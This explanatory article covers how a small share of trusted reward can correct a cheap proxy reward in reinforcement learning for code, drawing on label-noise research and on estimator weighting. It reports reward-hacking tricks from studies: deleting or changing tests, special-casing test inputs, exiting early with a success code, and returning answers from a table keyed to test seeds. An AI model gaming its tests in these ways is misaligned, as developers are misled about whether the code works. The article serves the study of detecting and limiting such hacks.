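# Can a small fraction of trustworthy reward keep a proxy-trained policy on target?

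## What are trusted reward and proxy reward, and why mix them?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated outputs more likely. For many tasks, developers have a cheap scoring procedure that is usually right and a reliable one that is too expensive to apply to every output. They can train on the cheap score alone and accept its mistakes, or train on the reliable score alone, in which case the model learns slowly from very few examples. They can also mix the two, but then they need to know the smallest share of reliable scores that works.

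Suppose a developer is training a language model to write code. The model writes a program for each problem, and the developer runs it on a short suite of tests. The reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Some programs pass but are still wrong, because they fail on inputs that the short suite doesn't include. A full suite would catch many of these, and an experienced engineer reading the code would catch more, but the developer can pay for such checks on only some of the programs.

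Developers do shorten test suites in this way. The team behind DeepCoder, a coding model with 14 billion parameters, scored programs on only the 15 hardest tests when a problem came with many, according to The Decoder's *Deepcoder 14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*. The economy is not always necessary. In Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B*, a model of the same size, every program had to pass every test, and problems had hundreds of tests on average. Expert time is harder to stretch. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, notes that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks for coding models, needed 404 engineer-hours to repair or retire 480 of its 731 tasks, about 50 minutes a task. Training produces outputs much faster than that. A single step in one of the coding experiments of Li, Wang and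 colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, generates 256 programs; at ten minutes of review apiece, an engineer would need 43 hours for the step. (Li and colleagues used an automatic check instead, cheap enough that they limited it by choice.)

The *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt. The short suite supplies the *proxy reward*, a score that is easy to obtain in large amounts and approximates what the developer wants. The full suite or the engineer supplies the *trusted reward*, a judgement reliable enough to treat as correct. Researchers call training on rewards from an automatic check, such as a test suite, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR).

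A *hack* is any output that the proxy accepts and the trusted check rejects, regardless of intent. An honest bug that the tests miss counts, as does a trick that looks deliberate. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists some of the tricks: changing or deleting the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a success code. Rajan found another among examples that developers had already used to train a model. The program recognised the random seeds in the test and returned answers from a built-in table.

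Hacks matter because the proxy rewards them just as it rewards correct work. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines p as the share of outputs that the proxy accepts and q as the share of those accepted outputs that are hacks. The average proxy reward is p, regardless of q, while the share of outputs that are correct is p(1 − q). Suppose that, from midway through training to a later point, p rises from 50% to 80% and q rises from 10% to 50%. The average proxy reward rises by thirty percentage points, but the share of correct outputs falls from 45% to 40%. Correctness falls whenever the loss from accepted outputs turning into hacks outweighs the gain from more outputs being accepted. *Over-optimisation* is training past the point where the trusted reward stops rising and starts to fall, and the proxy reward does not show when this happens.

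### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Most of the recent experiments use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO, an earlier standard method, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs from the current policy for each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. An output's *advantage* is its reward minus that average. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

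Four programs for one problem illustrate the arithmetic. Program A is correct, B is a hack, and C and D fail the short suite.

| Program | Proxy reward | Advantage | Reward after a trusted check of B | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | +0.50 | 1 | +0.75 |
| B (hack) | 1 | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |
| C (fails) | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |
| D (fails) | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |

With the proxy alone, the average reward is 0.5, and training reinforces the hack as strongly as the correct program. A trusted check of B lowers its reward to 0 and the average to 0.25, so B's advantage becomes negative. The other three advantages also change, although nobody has checked A, C or D, because GRPO compares each reward with the rest of its group. A's advantage grows by half, and the penalties on C and D are halved.

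If all four programs pass, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, even when all four are hacks. A hack that is the only program to pass has an advantage of +0.75, while a hack that passes alongside two correct programs has only +0.25. An undetected hack therefore gets the largest advantage on problems where the policy rarely passes.

The original GRPO strengthens this effect because it also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that the division gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions, where nearly all rewards are the same and the standard deviation is small. In a group of sixteen, a lone pass has an advantage of 0.94 before the division and 3.75 after it. If eight of the sixteen pass, each pass goes from 0.5 to 0.97. Some researchers now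 leave the division out, and this choice affects how correcting one reward changes the advantages in its group.

### The problem as researchers posed it in 2016

The idea of using a little trusted reward to guide a lot of training predates language models that write code. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists *scalable oversight* among five practical research problems. This is the problem of getting safe behaviour from a system when the true objective takes too much time or effort to evaluate often. In the paper's example, a designer wants to reward an office-cleaning robot according to how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the result for several hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the designer uses signals that are easier to check, such as whether the user looks happy or whether any dirt is visible. The paper suggests combining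 a few evaluations of the true objective with many evaluations of an imperfect proxy, which the designer might supply or the system might learn.

Amodei and colleagues formalized the problem as *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, drawing heavily on an informal essay of that name by Paul Christiano, a co-author. An agent attempts a task many times, and each attempt is an episode. The agent's performance on every episode counts, but it sees its reward on only a small fraction of them, the labelled episodes. In one version, these are a random sample. In the other, which Amodei and colleagues thought more interesting, the agent requests the reward on whichever episodes would teach it most. The simplest approach is to discard the unlabelled episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest, but this generally learns very slowly. The aim is to learn almost as fast and as robustly as if every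 episode were labelled. As a first experiment, they proposed simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes. They expected this to work because the reward is so simple.

In this formulation, the agent's objective is always the trusted reward, and it uses signals that are easier to obtain only as evidence about that reward. The cleaning robot might discover that a user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed evaluation, and that visible dirt is a rougher guide but easier to check. Amodei and colleagues were optimistic that the robot would avoid sweeping a mess under the rug, because doing so would only spoil its own evidence.

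RLVR gives no such protection, because the proxy is normally the training signal itself, so a failure that the proxy misses earns a reward of 1. Adding some labels doesn't automatically restore the 2016 setup. One of the methods that Amodei and colleagues proposed trains a model on the labelled episodes to predict the reward on the others, but that predictor is also a proxy and makes its own mistakes.

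### Number, fraction, weight and placement

"A small amount of trusted reward" can mean a small number of trusted labels or a small fraction of outputs with trusted labels. If a training run produces 10,000 programs and the developer applies the trusted check to 200, the *number* of trusted labels is 200 and the *trusted fraction* is 2%.

The number of checks determines how much the developer can learn about the proxy. If one accepted program in ten is a hack, a random sample of 200 accepted programs will estimate that rate with a standard error of about two percentage points. The estimate would be about as precise if the run had produced a million programs, even though the sample would then be a tiny fraction of them. The fraction of outputs checked determines how much of the reward the checks correct directly. With random checks on 2% of outputs, about 98 hacks in every 100 keep their full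 reward.

Developers can also change the *trusted weight*, which is how strongly the trusted examples count in the training objective. If each of the 200 checked programs counts ten times, they make up about 17% of the total weight but still only 2% of the examples. Increasing the weight takes no extra expert time, but it adds no information and magnifies any peculiarities of those 200 programs.

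The number of hacks the trusted checks catch also depends on which outputs the developer checks. Suppose the short suite accepts 4,000 of the 10,000 programs, and 400 of those are hacks. If the developer draws the 200 checks from all the programs, about 80 land on accepted ones and catch about 8 hacks. If the developer checks only accepted programs, the 200 checks catch about 20. Checking the rejected programs would add no information, since a full suite that contains the short one rejects whatever the short one rejects. Applying the trusted check to an output that the proxy has already scored is an *audit*, and the audit rate is the share of eligible outputs that get one. Here the audit rate is 200 in 4,000, or 5%, although the trusted fraction is still 2%. The choice of which accepted outputs to audit can also matter a great deal. In one of Li and colleagues' two environments, with the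 same budget rule and the same penalty for a caught hack, one way of choosing what to audit drove hacking to near zero, while random choice left it above a third of outputs.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

How much 200 checks can help also depends on what kind of mistakes the proxy makes. A *random error* does not depend on anything the policy can control. For example, a faulty scorer might pass one in five wrong programs at random. The policy cannot raise a wrong program's chance of passing, so the rate stays at one in five throughout training. Correct programs still earn more on average, provided that the scorer accepts them more often than it accepts wrong ones (the gap between those two rates is Youden's index).

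An *exploitable error* is one that the policy can learn to trigger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sums with decimal numbers, using a checker deliberately designed to accept wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. The models learned to give such answers, and by about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer they gave. Almost all outputs then earned the same reward, and progress stalled below the level reached with an accurate checker. Systematic errors do not always stall progress. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and kept improving, with some delay.

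Unlike the flawed checker's errors, the errors in a fixed dataset don't change during training. If 10% of the photographs in a collection have wrong labels, the same photographs have the same wrong labels when training ends. The errors may follow a pattern, as when annotators mistake huskies for wolves, and a model may memorise them, but it cannot add to them. Checking a random sample once therefore gives an estimate of the error rate that holds for the whole of training.

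A policy generates its own training data. In the analysis by Moya and colleagues, the checker and the set of hacks available for each prompt stay fixed, but how often the policy samples those hacks changes. When a hack earns reward, the policy produces it more often, and it then earns more reward. Part of the pressure towards hacks is proportional to their existing share of accepted outputs, so hacking can reinforce itself, although what the policy learns from correct outputs can counteract this. *DeepSeekMath* shows that a policy's drift can also be useful. Training on fresh samples from the current policy did about as well at first as training on samples from the initial model, and clearly better later, once the two had moved apart. Because the policy's outputs change during training, an error rate measured on the initial model's outputs goes out of date.

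Cleaning the tests before training only partly helps. When Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepCoder, they found flawed or missing tests in popular coding datasets and kept only problems whose official solutions passed every test. This filter removes tests that reject correct programs, but it does not by itself find tests that accept wrong ones.

The number of wrong programs a test suite accepts also depends on which model writes them. Rajan asked two of Anthropic's models to find patches that would pass the tests of 49 real bug-fixing tasks without fixing the bug. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. This measure is generous because it counts any passing patch that behaves differently from the reference fix on some input. When only inputs described in the bug report were counted, the figures were 8.2% and 21.8%. Ordinary training does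 not prompt models to cheat, but a policy grows more capable while its tests stay the same, so a sample of trusted checks from the start of training may miss the hacks that the policy finds later.

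## How much do a few clean labels help when most labels are wrong?

Before they trained language models on unit tests, researchers faced a version of this problem in *supervised learning*, where a model learns from a fixed set of labeled examples. Labels scraped from web pages or bought from crowdworkers are plentiful but often wrong, while expert labels are scarce. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups tested how far a small trusted set could make up for a large set of bad labels. In one of the best results, an image classifier trained with 100 trusted labels stayed within three percentage points of its usual accuracy even though 80% of the other labels were wrong. That figure overstates the effect of the trusted labels, though, because the classifier also learned much of what it knew from the untrusted data.

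Most of these experiments use the same few image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 small training photographs, in 10 and 100 classes, so random guessing is right 10% or 1% of the time. The experimenters start with correct labels, corrupt most of them, keep a few intact as the trusted set, and test the trained classifier on correct labels.

### Random mistakes cancel out

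A network can learn from mostly wrong labels without any trusted set. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labelled images to correctly labelled ones without marking which were which. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network classified 91% of MNIST digits correctly. With ten random labels per correct one, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85%. With five per correct one on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the network's top five guesses included the right class 70% of the time.

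Suppose an image of a 7 gets 100 random labels and one correct label. It then has about eleven 7s and ten of each other digit. Over a large batch, the effects of the wrong labels roughly cancel, so the network can still learn from the small surplus of 7s. Rolnick and colleagues also biased the errors towards particular wrong digits, with twenty noisy labels per correct one. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong digit was about as frequent as the right one.

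The fraction of correct labels can therefore be tiny, as long as there are still many of them. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Across the experiments, the number needed grew slightly faster than the ratio of noisy to correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues limited their claim to non-adversarial noise.

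### Estimating the error pattern

Real mistakes usually have a direction. Annotators confuse trucks with cars more often than with frogs, and if they do it often enough, the errors no longer cancel. *Gold loss correction*, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, uses the trusted set to measure the direction of the errors and then allows for it in training:

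1. Train a classifier on the noisy labels as they stand. It learns to predict the label an annotator would give, mistakes included.
2. Run that classifier on the trusted examples and average its predictions separately for each true class. If it gives the trusted trucks an average of 70% "truck" and 30% "car", those numbers form the truck row of a *corruption matrix*, whose entries estimate how often each true class receives each noisy label.
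3. Train a second classifier to predict true classes. For each noisy example, use the matrix to convert its predicted probabilities into probabilities of noisy labels, and compute the loss against the noisy label.
4. For trusted examples, skip the conversion and compute the loss directly.

Two classes are enough to show how the conversion works. Suppose annotators label 40% of class A as B, and 10% of class B as A. In a large batch of examples, 65% of the labels say B. If p is the true share of B, then the B labels come from mislabelled As and correctly labelled Bs:

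0.4(1 − p) + 0.9p = 0.65

This simplifies to 0.4 + 0.5p = 0.65, so p = 0.5. Treating the noisy labels as correct would overstate the probability of class B by 15 percentage points. Gold loss correction reaches p = 0.5 without solving the equation explicitly, because the second classifier fits the noisy labels best when it predicts 0.5, which the matrix turns into 0.65.

The coefficient 0.5 is the difference between how often annotators give the label B to examples of B and to examples of A (0.9 − 0.4), which is Youden's index for the annotators. Solving for p means dividing by this coefficient, so an error of one point in the 65% becomes an error of two points in p. Errors in the matrix also change the result. If the developer put A's error rate at 30% instead of 40%, the answer would be 58%. An error of that size would be common if the developer counted mistakes among only 25 trusted examples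 of class A, because the standard error would be about ten points. Gold loss correction reduces this problem by averaging predicted probabilities instead of counting individual labels, and it doesn't need noisy labels for the trusted examples. But it assumes that the noisy label depends on the true class only through the image, which holds when the image determines the class.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method at eleven noise strengths from 0 to 100% and reported the area under the error curve, which is roughly the average error. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the labels trusted (2,500 images), a network trained on the trusted images alone had an error of 39.6%. When the noise changed labels in each class to one particular other class, training on everything without correction gave 53.3%, and gold loss correction gave 6.6%. An earlier method that estimates the matrix from the noisy data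 alone gave 38.6%. Without trusted labels, a dataset in which annotators have swapped most of the trucks and cars looks the same as one in which the two names have changed places, but a few trusted labels are enough to tell them apart. On a set of house-number photographs, trusting 0.1% of the labels cut the error under this kind of noise from 51.0% to 19.4%.

When the noise was uniform across classes, the trusted labels mattered much less. The error on CIFAR-10 was 9.0% with gold loss correction and 9.1% with the earlier method.

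Another of their tests looks more like a proxy reward, because the noisy labels came from a deliberately undertrained classifier that was right only 40% of the time on CIFAR-10. With 500 trusted images, or 1%, accuracy was 37% from the trusted images alone, 72% from all the labels uncorrected, and 73% with gold loss correction. Adding the noisy labels nearly doubled accuracy even though most were wrong, and correcting them added about one point. With 5,000 trusted images, the three figures were 69%, 74% and 81%, so correction helped more with the larger trusted set.

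### Weighting each example by its effect on the trusted set

A corruption matrix treats all examples of a class, such as trucks, the same way. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) instead gives each noisy example its own weight, recomputed at every training step. The method compares the direction in which each example would move the network's parameters, its *gradient* step, with the direction that would most reduce the loss on the trusted examples. If the two directions agree, the example's weight is proportional to the dot product of the two gradients. If they conflict, its weight is zero. For example, three examples with dot products of 2, 1 and −1 get weights of two-thirds, one-third and zero. The extra calculations roughly triple the training time.

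Ren and colleagues corrupted 40% of the labels, either by spreading the errors over all the other classes or by assigning them all to a single "background" class. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The trusted set has 1,000 images in every column except the third, where it has 100.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, errors spread | CIFAR-100, errors spread | CIFAR-10, errors to one class | CIFAR-100, errors to one class |
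|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted images only | 46.6 | 9.9 | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Noisy labels only | 68.0 | 50.7 | 59.5 | 37.8 |
| Noisy labels, then fine-tuning on trusted images | 78.7 | 54.5 | 82.8 | 54.2 |
| Random weights, no trusted images | 86.1 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 36.6 |
| Learned weights | 86.9 | 61.3 | 86.7 | 59.3 |
| Ordinary training without noise | 95.5 | 78.2 | 92.5 | 68.1 |

Learned weights beat either source of labels alone by a wide margin. But when the errors were spread across classes, random weights did almost as well on CIFAR-10 without using any trusted labels. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser, making it harder for the network to memorise wrong labels. When all the errors went to one class, random weights fell far behind. This is what one would expect if trusted labels matter mainly when errors favour particular classes.

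Even then, a simpler method achieved much of the gain. Stopping training early and fine-tuning on the 100 trusted images gave 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, only 1.5 points below learned weights. Learned weights had the clearest advantage when the trusted set was very small. Cutting the set to 15 images lowered their accuracy by about two points, while the accuracy of fine-tuning fell sharply. Learned weights stopped improving beyond 100 images, and fine-tuning had caught up by about 1,000.

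Other groups have had less success with the method. When Hendrycks and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise and 5% of labels trusted, its error was 30.5%, only slightly below the 31.9% without correction. They were testing a competitor to their own method, so the comparison isn't neutral. But later theory gives one reason why learned weights can fail. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed very wide networks on data with well-separated classes. Early in training, the weights of correctly labelled examples rise to one and those of wrongly labelled examples fall to zero. The weights stay there until the network has fitted the trusted set. The trusted loss then has almost no gradient to compare with, so approximation errors dominate the weights and wrongly labelled examples can regain weight.

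Zhang, Holtz and colleagues compare each training example's features and label with those of the trusted images. This gives a signal that doesn't vanish as the loss on the trusted images falls. With 2,000 trusted images and 40% of CIFAR-100 labels shifted to similar classes, their method reached 73.2% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for ordinary training.

### Replacing wrong labels

Giving a mislabelled example zero weight also throws away its image. At 80% noise, a perfect filter would discard four-fifths of the dataset. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Effective Supervision from Severe Label Noise*, therefore let the network relabel examples as well as reweight them. For each image with an untrusted label, the method chooses between the given label and the network's guess, averaged over altered copies of the image. It keeps the given label if moving the training label towards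 it would reduce the loss on the trusted examples, and otherwise uses the guess.

With ten trusted images per class, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.9% at 40% label noise and 93.7% at 80%, compared with 96.1% for ordinary training without noise. The corresponding figures for CIFAR-100 were 80.2% and 75.5%, compared with 81.6%. With one trusted image per class, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 94.5% at 40% noise, but at 80% it fell to 87.9% and varied widely between runs.

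For a trusted-only baseline, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues discarded the noisy labels but kept the images, an approach known as *semi-supervised learning*. This is a much stronger baseline than training on the trusted images alone. With ten trusted images per class, their improved version of an existing semi-supervised method reached 94.5% on CIFAR-10, slightly better than the full method with labels that were 80% wrong. Noisy labels can therefore add nothing once a learner makes good use of unlabelled data. On CIFAR-100, the semi-supervised method reached 67.3%, and using the noisy labels added about eight points.

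Their breakdown of the method also shows that most of the gains came not from relabelling but from *mixup*, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, and from a consistency penalty for predicting different classes for altered copies of one image. On CIFAR-100 at 80% noise, learned weights alone gave 33.5% accuracy. Adding relabelling raised this to 36.0%, and stronger image alterations added another point. Mixup then raised accuracy to 61.8%, and the consistency penalty raised it to 75.4%. Removing relabelling from the complete method lowered accuracy by 1.4 points at 80% noise and raised it by 1.1 points at 40%. Mixup and the consistency penalty both make memorisation harder, and the penalty doesn't use labels.

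The kind of error again mattered more than its frequency. When a network trained on a small part of the data produced the noisy labels, 34% of them were wrong, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.3%. With the same number of trusted images, the same method had done better on labels with 80% random errors.

### Updates from language models

By 2025 and 2026, researchers were applying these ideas to language models. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared more than twenty methods for training reward models, the networks that score a language model's outputs during reinforcement learning. The researchers kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, at a rate that varied by example. The table shows R² on three datasets of rated responses, where 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average.

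| Method | Uses the clean 5% | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Gold loss correction | Yes | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| Learned weights (a 2019 version) | Yes | 0.062 | 0.423 | 0.716 |
| Reweighting and relabelling | Yes | 0.123 | 0.434 | 0.728 |
| Best method without clean labels | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

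The three older approaches all did better than no correction, but the best recent method that uses no clean labels beat them on every dataset. A good model of the errors mattered more than a clean set. CleanRM estimates two error rates for each example, the chance that a good response gets a bad label and the chance of the reverse. It chooses the rates that make the corrected labels and their responses, taken together, resemble the clean set as closely as possible.

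CleanRM's correction applies the same two-class calculation to each label. It counts a B label as 1 and an A label as 0, subtracts 0.4, and divides by 0.5, so each B label becomes 1.2 and each A label becomes −0.8. Neither value is a valid probability, but when 65% of the labels are B, they average 0.5, which is correct. When Pan and colleagues replaced the separate error-rate estimates with a single error rate for the whole dataset, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100.

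Better reward models also led to safer policies. Pan and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B against reward models built from the PKU-SafeRLHF data. Its safety score on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, was 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model and 0.794 with CleanRM's. These results are little guide to datasets in which most labels are wrong, because the highest noise rate in the experiment that varied it was 20%. The main comparison also has no reward model trained on the clean 5% alone, so it is unclear how much the noisy labels contributed.

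Some developers now use a stronger language model in place of the trusted set. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) describes a method for fine-tuning text classifiers in which GPT-4o labels every text. If its label matches the original, the method uses the text as a clean example to train a detector of wrong labels. GPT-4o then relabels the texts that the detector rejects. This is cheap, but GPT-4o can make the same mistake as the original labeller, so a matching label is less reliable than a trusted one.

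### Which assumptions a learning policy breaks

All these methods assume, in some form, that the errors are fixed before training starts, that the trusted examples come from the same distribution as the rest, and that the error pattern stays the same throughout. *TrustNet* (Ghiassi, Younesian and colleagues, 2020), which learns the error pattern from a trusted 10% of the data, explicitly requires the original labels in that 10% to have the same pattern and rate of errors as the labels in the rest of the data.

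In reinforcement learning, the first assumption can still hold for individual outputs, because a fixed test suite always gives the same program the same score. The other two assumptions can fail as training changes which programs the policy writes.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that wrong labels affect reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) differently from image classification. In image classification, every wrong label contributes to the loss. In RLVR, a wrong answer in the key earns reward only if the policy produces that answer. If the policy sometimes does, training reinforces the mistake. If it never does, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. Yang and colleagues add that a corruption matrix doesn't suit answer keys, because free-form answers have no fixed list of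 classes.

Their own remedy relabels problems without a trusted set, replacing an entry in the answer key with the policy's most common answer once that answer has been consistent and increasingly frequent over training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 mathematics problems, half of which had keyed answers that the model would almost never give. Relabelling raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 36.1% to 44.9%. Their theory assumes that the policy starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong one in the key. If a policy consistently makes the same mistake, this procedure could write that mistake into the key.

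A proxy that only accepts or rejects has just two labels, so a matrix of error rates does fit it, but keeping the matrix up to date is difficult. When the proxy accepts 40% of incorrect programs and 90% of correct ones, an overall acceptance rate of 65% means that half the programs are correct. This calculation remains valid throughout training if the false acceptances are random errors.

Suppose instead that the policy learns which incorrect programs pass, and the proxy now accepts 80% of the incorrect programs it writes. If half of all its programs are still correct, the acceptance rate rises to 85%. A developer who still uses the original error rates solves 0.4 + 0.5p = 0.85 and concludes that 90% of the programs are correct. Methods for correcting noisy rewards that rely on fixed error rates have the same weakness. Learned weights and relabelling can also fail if their trusted set was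 collected before the policy found its newest hacks.

Fresh trusted checks on the policy's current outputs would make the trusted examples representative again and reveal the new 80% rate. The equation would then be 0.8 + 0.1p = 0.85, which correctly gives p = 50%. But the developer would divide by 0.1 instead of 0.5, so a one-point error in the acceptance rate would move the estimate by ten points instead of two. As the policy gets better at exploiting the proxy, the developer needs newer trusted labels and more of them.

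## How much weight should the trusted data get?

When a developer has a few trusted labels and many proxy labels, the best weight for the trusted labels usually lies between counting every label equally and ignoring the proxy. That weight depends mainly on how the proxy's bias compares with the noise in the trusted sample. The simple case of estimating a single average shows why.

### Weighing two averages

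Suppose a developer wants to know the average grade that experts would give a model's answers. An expert grades 100 randomly chosen answers, and an automatic grader grades 10,000 others. Both sets of grades have a standard deviation of one point, but the automatic grades are 0.1 points too high on average.

The expert's average has no bias, but its variance, v, is 1/100, or 0.01, because 100 answers are a small sample. The automatic grader's average has a variance, u, of only 0.0001 and a bias, b, of 0.1. If the developer gives the expert's average a weight of w and the automatic grader's average a weight of 1 − w, the expected squared error of the combined estimate is

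w²v + (1 − w)²(u + b²)

The first term is the noise from the trusted sample, and the second is the noise and bias from the proxy. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = (u + b²) / (v + u + b²)

In this example, the best weight is 0.0101/0.0201, or about 0.50.

| Trusted weight | Error from the trusted sample | Error from the proxy | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
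| 0 (proxy alone) | 0 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| 0.01 (every label counts equally) | 0.0000 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.0082 | 0.0083 |
| 0.25 | 0.0006 | 0.0057 | 0.0063 |
| 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 0.75 | 0.0056 | 0.0006 | 0.0063 |
| 0.90 | 0.0081 | 0.0001 | 0.0082 |
| 1 (trusted labels alone) | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |

The error is a U-shaped function of the weight on the trusted data, and its minimum is half the error from using either source alone. Any weight between about 0.35 and 0.65 keeps the error within 10% of that minimum, so the developer doesn't need to find the best weight exactly.

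Simple pooling gives the trusted labels far too little weight. If all 10,100 labels count equally, the trusted ones have a combined weight of 0.01, and the error is barely lower than with the proxy alone. To reach the best weight, each trusted label has to count about 100 times as much as a proxy label. With these variances, the exact multiple is 1 plus b² times the number of proxy labels, so it grows as the developer adds proxy labels.

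If every label counts equally, a developer would get a better estimate by discarding 9,900 of the 10,000 proxy labels. With 100 labels of each kind, the error is 0.0075. Under equal weighting, more proxy data makes the estimate worse once the added bias outweighs the reduction in noise. At the best weight, more proxy data never makes the estimate worse, but it soon stops helping much. The 10,000 proxy labels then reduce the error as much as 99 extra expert grades would, and an unlimited number would only match 100, because the bias would remain.

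### Choosing the weight when the bias is unknown

The formula for the best weight requires the proxy's bias, which the developer doesn't know. The obvious estimate is the difference between the two averages, but in the grading example its standard error is 0.1, as large as the bias itself. An observed difference of zero would give a trusted weight of 0.01, and a difference of 0.2 would give 0.80, though both differences are only one standard error from the true bias.

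Medical researchers have a similar problem when they combine a small randomised trial with a large observational study that may be biased. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, point out that when the two estimates are independent, measuring the bias by comparing them is at least as hard as measuring the original quantity from the trusted data. For a single quantity, no method of combining the two estimates beats the trusted estimate at every level of bias.

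Oberst and colleagues simulated several methods, including a simple one that puts the observed difference into the formula. In one simulation, where the two sources were equally precise, the simple method had less error than the trusted estimate until the bias reached about two standard errors. It did worst when the bias was between three and five standard errors, which was large enough to add substantial error but still hard to detect. With larger biases, the method gave the biased source little weight, so its error returned to that of the trusted estimate. The simple method tolerated more bias than any of the four published alternatives in every setting they simulated. Even so, they advise that combining the sources may be a mistake when substantial bias is likely.

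*Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) relates the weighted average to Stein's paradox, a classical result in statistics. When a developer estimates at least three quantities at once and the noise is normally distributed, they can choose the weight from the data and still reduce the total expected error, however far off the second source is. As Oberst and colleagues note, this guarantee covers only the total, so the estimate of any one quantity can still get worse.

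### When should a developer drop the proxy?

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) studied the same trade-off for classifiers. A developer has many labelled examples from a *source domain*, such as book reviews, but only a few from the *target domain*, such as clothing reviews. The developer chooses the classifier that minimises α times its error on the target examples plus (1 − α) times its error on the source examples. The α corresponds to the trusted weight.

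If β is the share of the m training examples that come from the target domain, the classifier's true target error probably exceeds the lowest achievable error by no more than a bound that, apart from constants, is

2B√(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)) + 2(1 − α)A

The first term measures noise. B is roughly √(d/m), where d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the classifier is. This term is smallest when α equals β, so that every example counts equally, and it grows as the weight concentrates on a few examples. The second term measures the mismatch between the domains and falls to zero when α is 1. A depends on how much the two domains' input distributions differ and on the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve across both domains.

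With enough target examples, this bound is lowest when the developer ignores the source data, even if there is an infinite amount of it. Starting from α = 1, shifting a little weight to the source data reduces the noise term at a rate of 2√(d/n), where n is the number of target examples, and increases the mismatch term at a rate of 2A. The shift lowers the bound only if n is less than d/A². Ben-David and colleagues chose d = 1,601 and A = 0.715 to resemble their review data, which puts the cut-off at about 3,130 target examples. With only 1,000 target examples and 10,000 source examples, the best α is about 0.27, three times the target examples' share of the data.

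The grading example has no such cut-off. In it, the error from the proxy grows with the square of its weight, so a very small weight adds almost no error and still removes some noise. In the bound, the mismatch adds error in proportion to the source data's weight. Whether a developer should drop a proxy entirely or keep it at a small weight therefore depends partly on how error is measured.

Ben-David and colleagues also varied the weight α in experiments on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target. The bound was much too loose to predict the actual error, but the measured error curves had a shape similar to the bound's. The best α rose with the number of target examples, and with enough of them the classifier did best without the source data.

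When the bound is applied to a proxy reward, all the mismatch is in the labels if the developer gives trusted labels to a random sample of the outputs that the proxy scores. The two sets of inputs then have the same distribution, and A is at least the rate at which the proxy and the trusted check disagree. For 10,000 programs that include 400 hacks, the disagreement rate is 4%. With the same 1,601-dimensional classifier, the cut-off could be as high as a million trusted labels. A developer with scarce expert time is unlikely to collect enough trusted labels to justify discarding a proxy that accurate.

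But this kind of mismatch is harder to measure. Ben-David and colleagues could estimate the difference between two sets of reviews without any labels, by training a classifier to tell them apart. They left out the combined error of the best single classifier because they expected it to be small for reviews. They note that estimating it would require enough target labels to make the source data unnecessary.

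### Experiments that mix real and synthetic data

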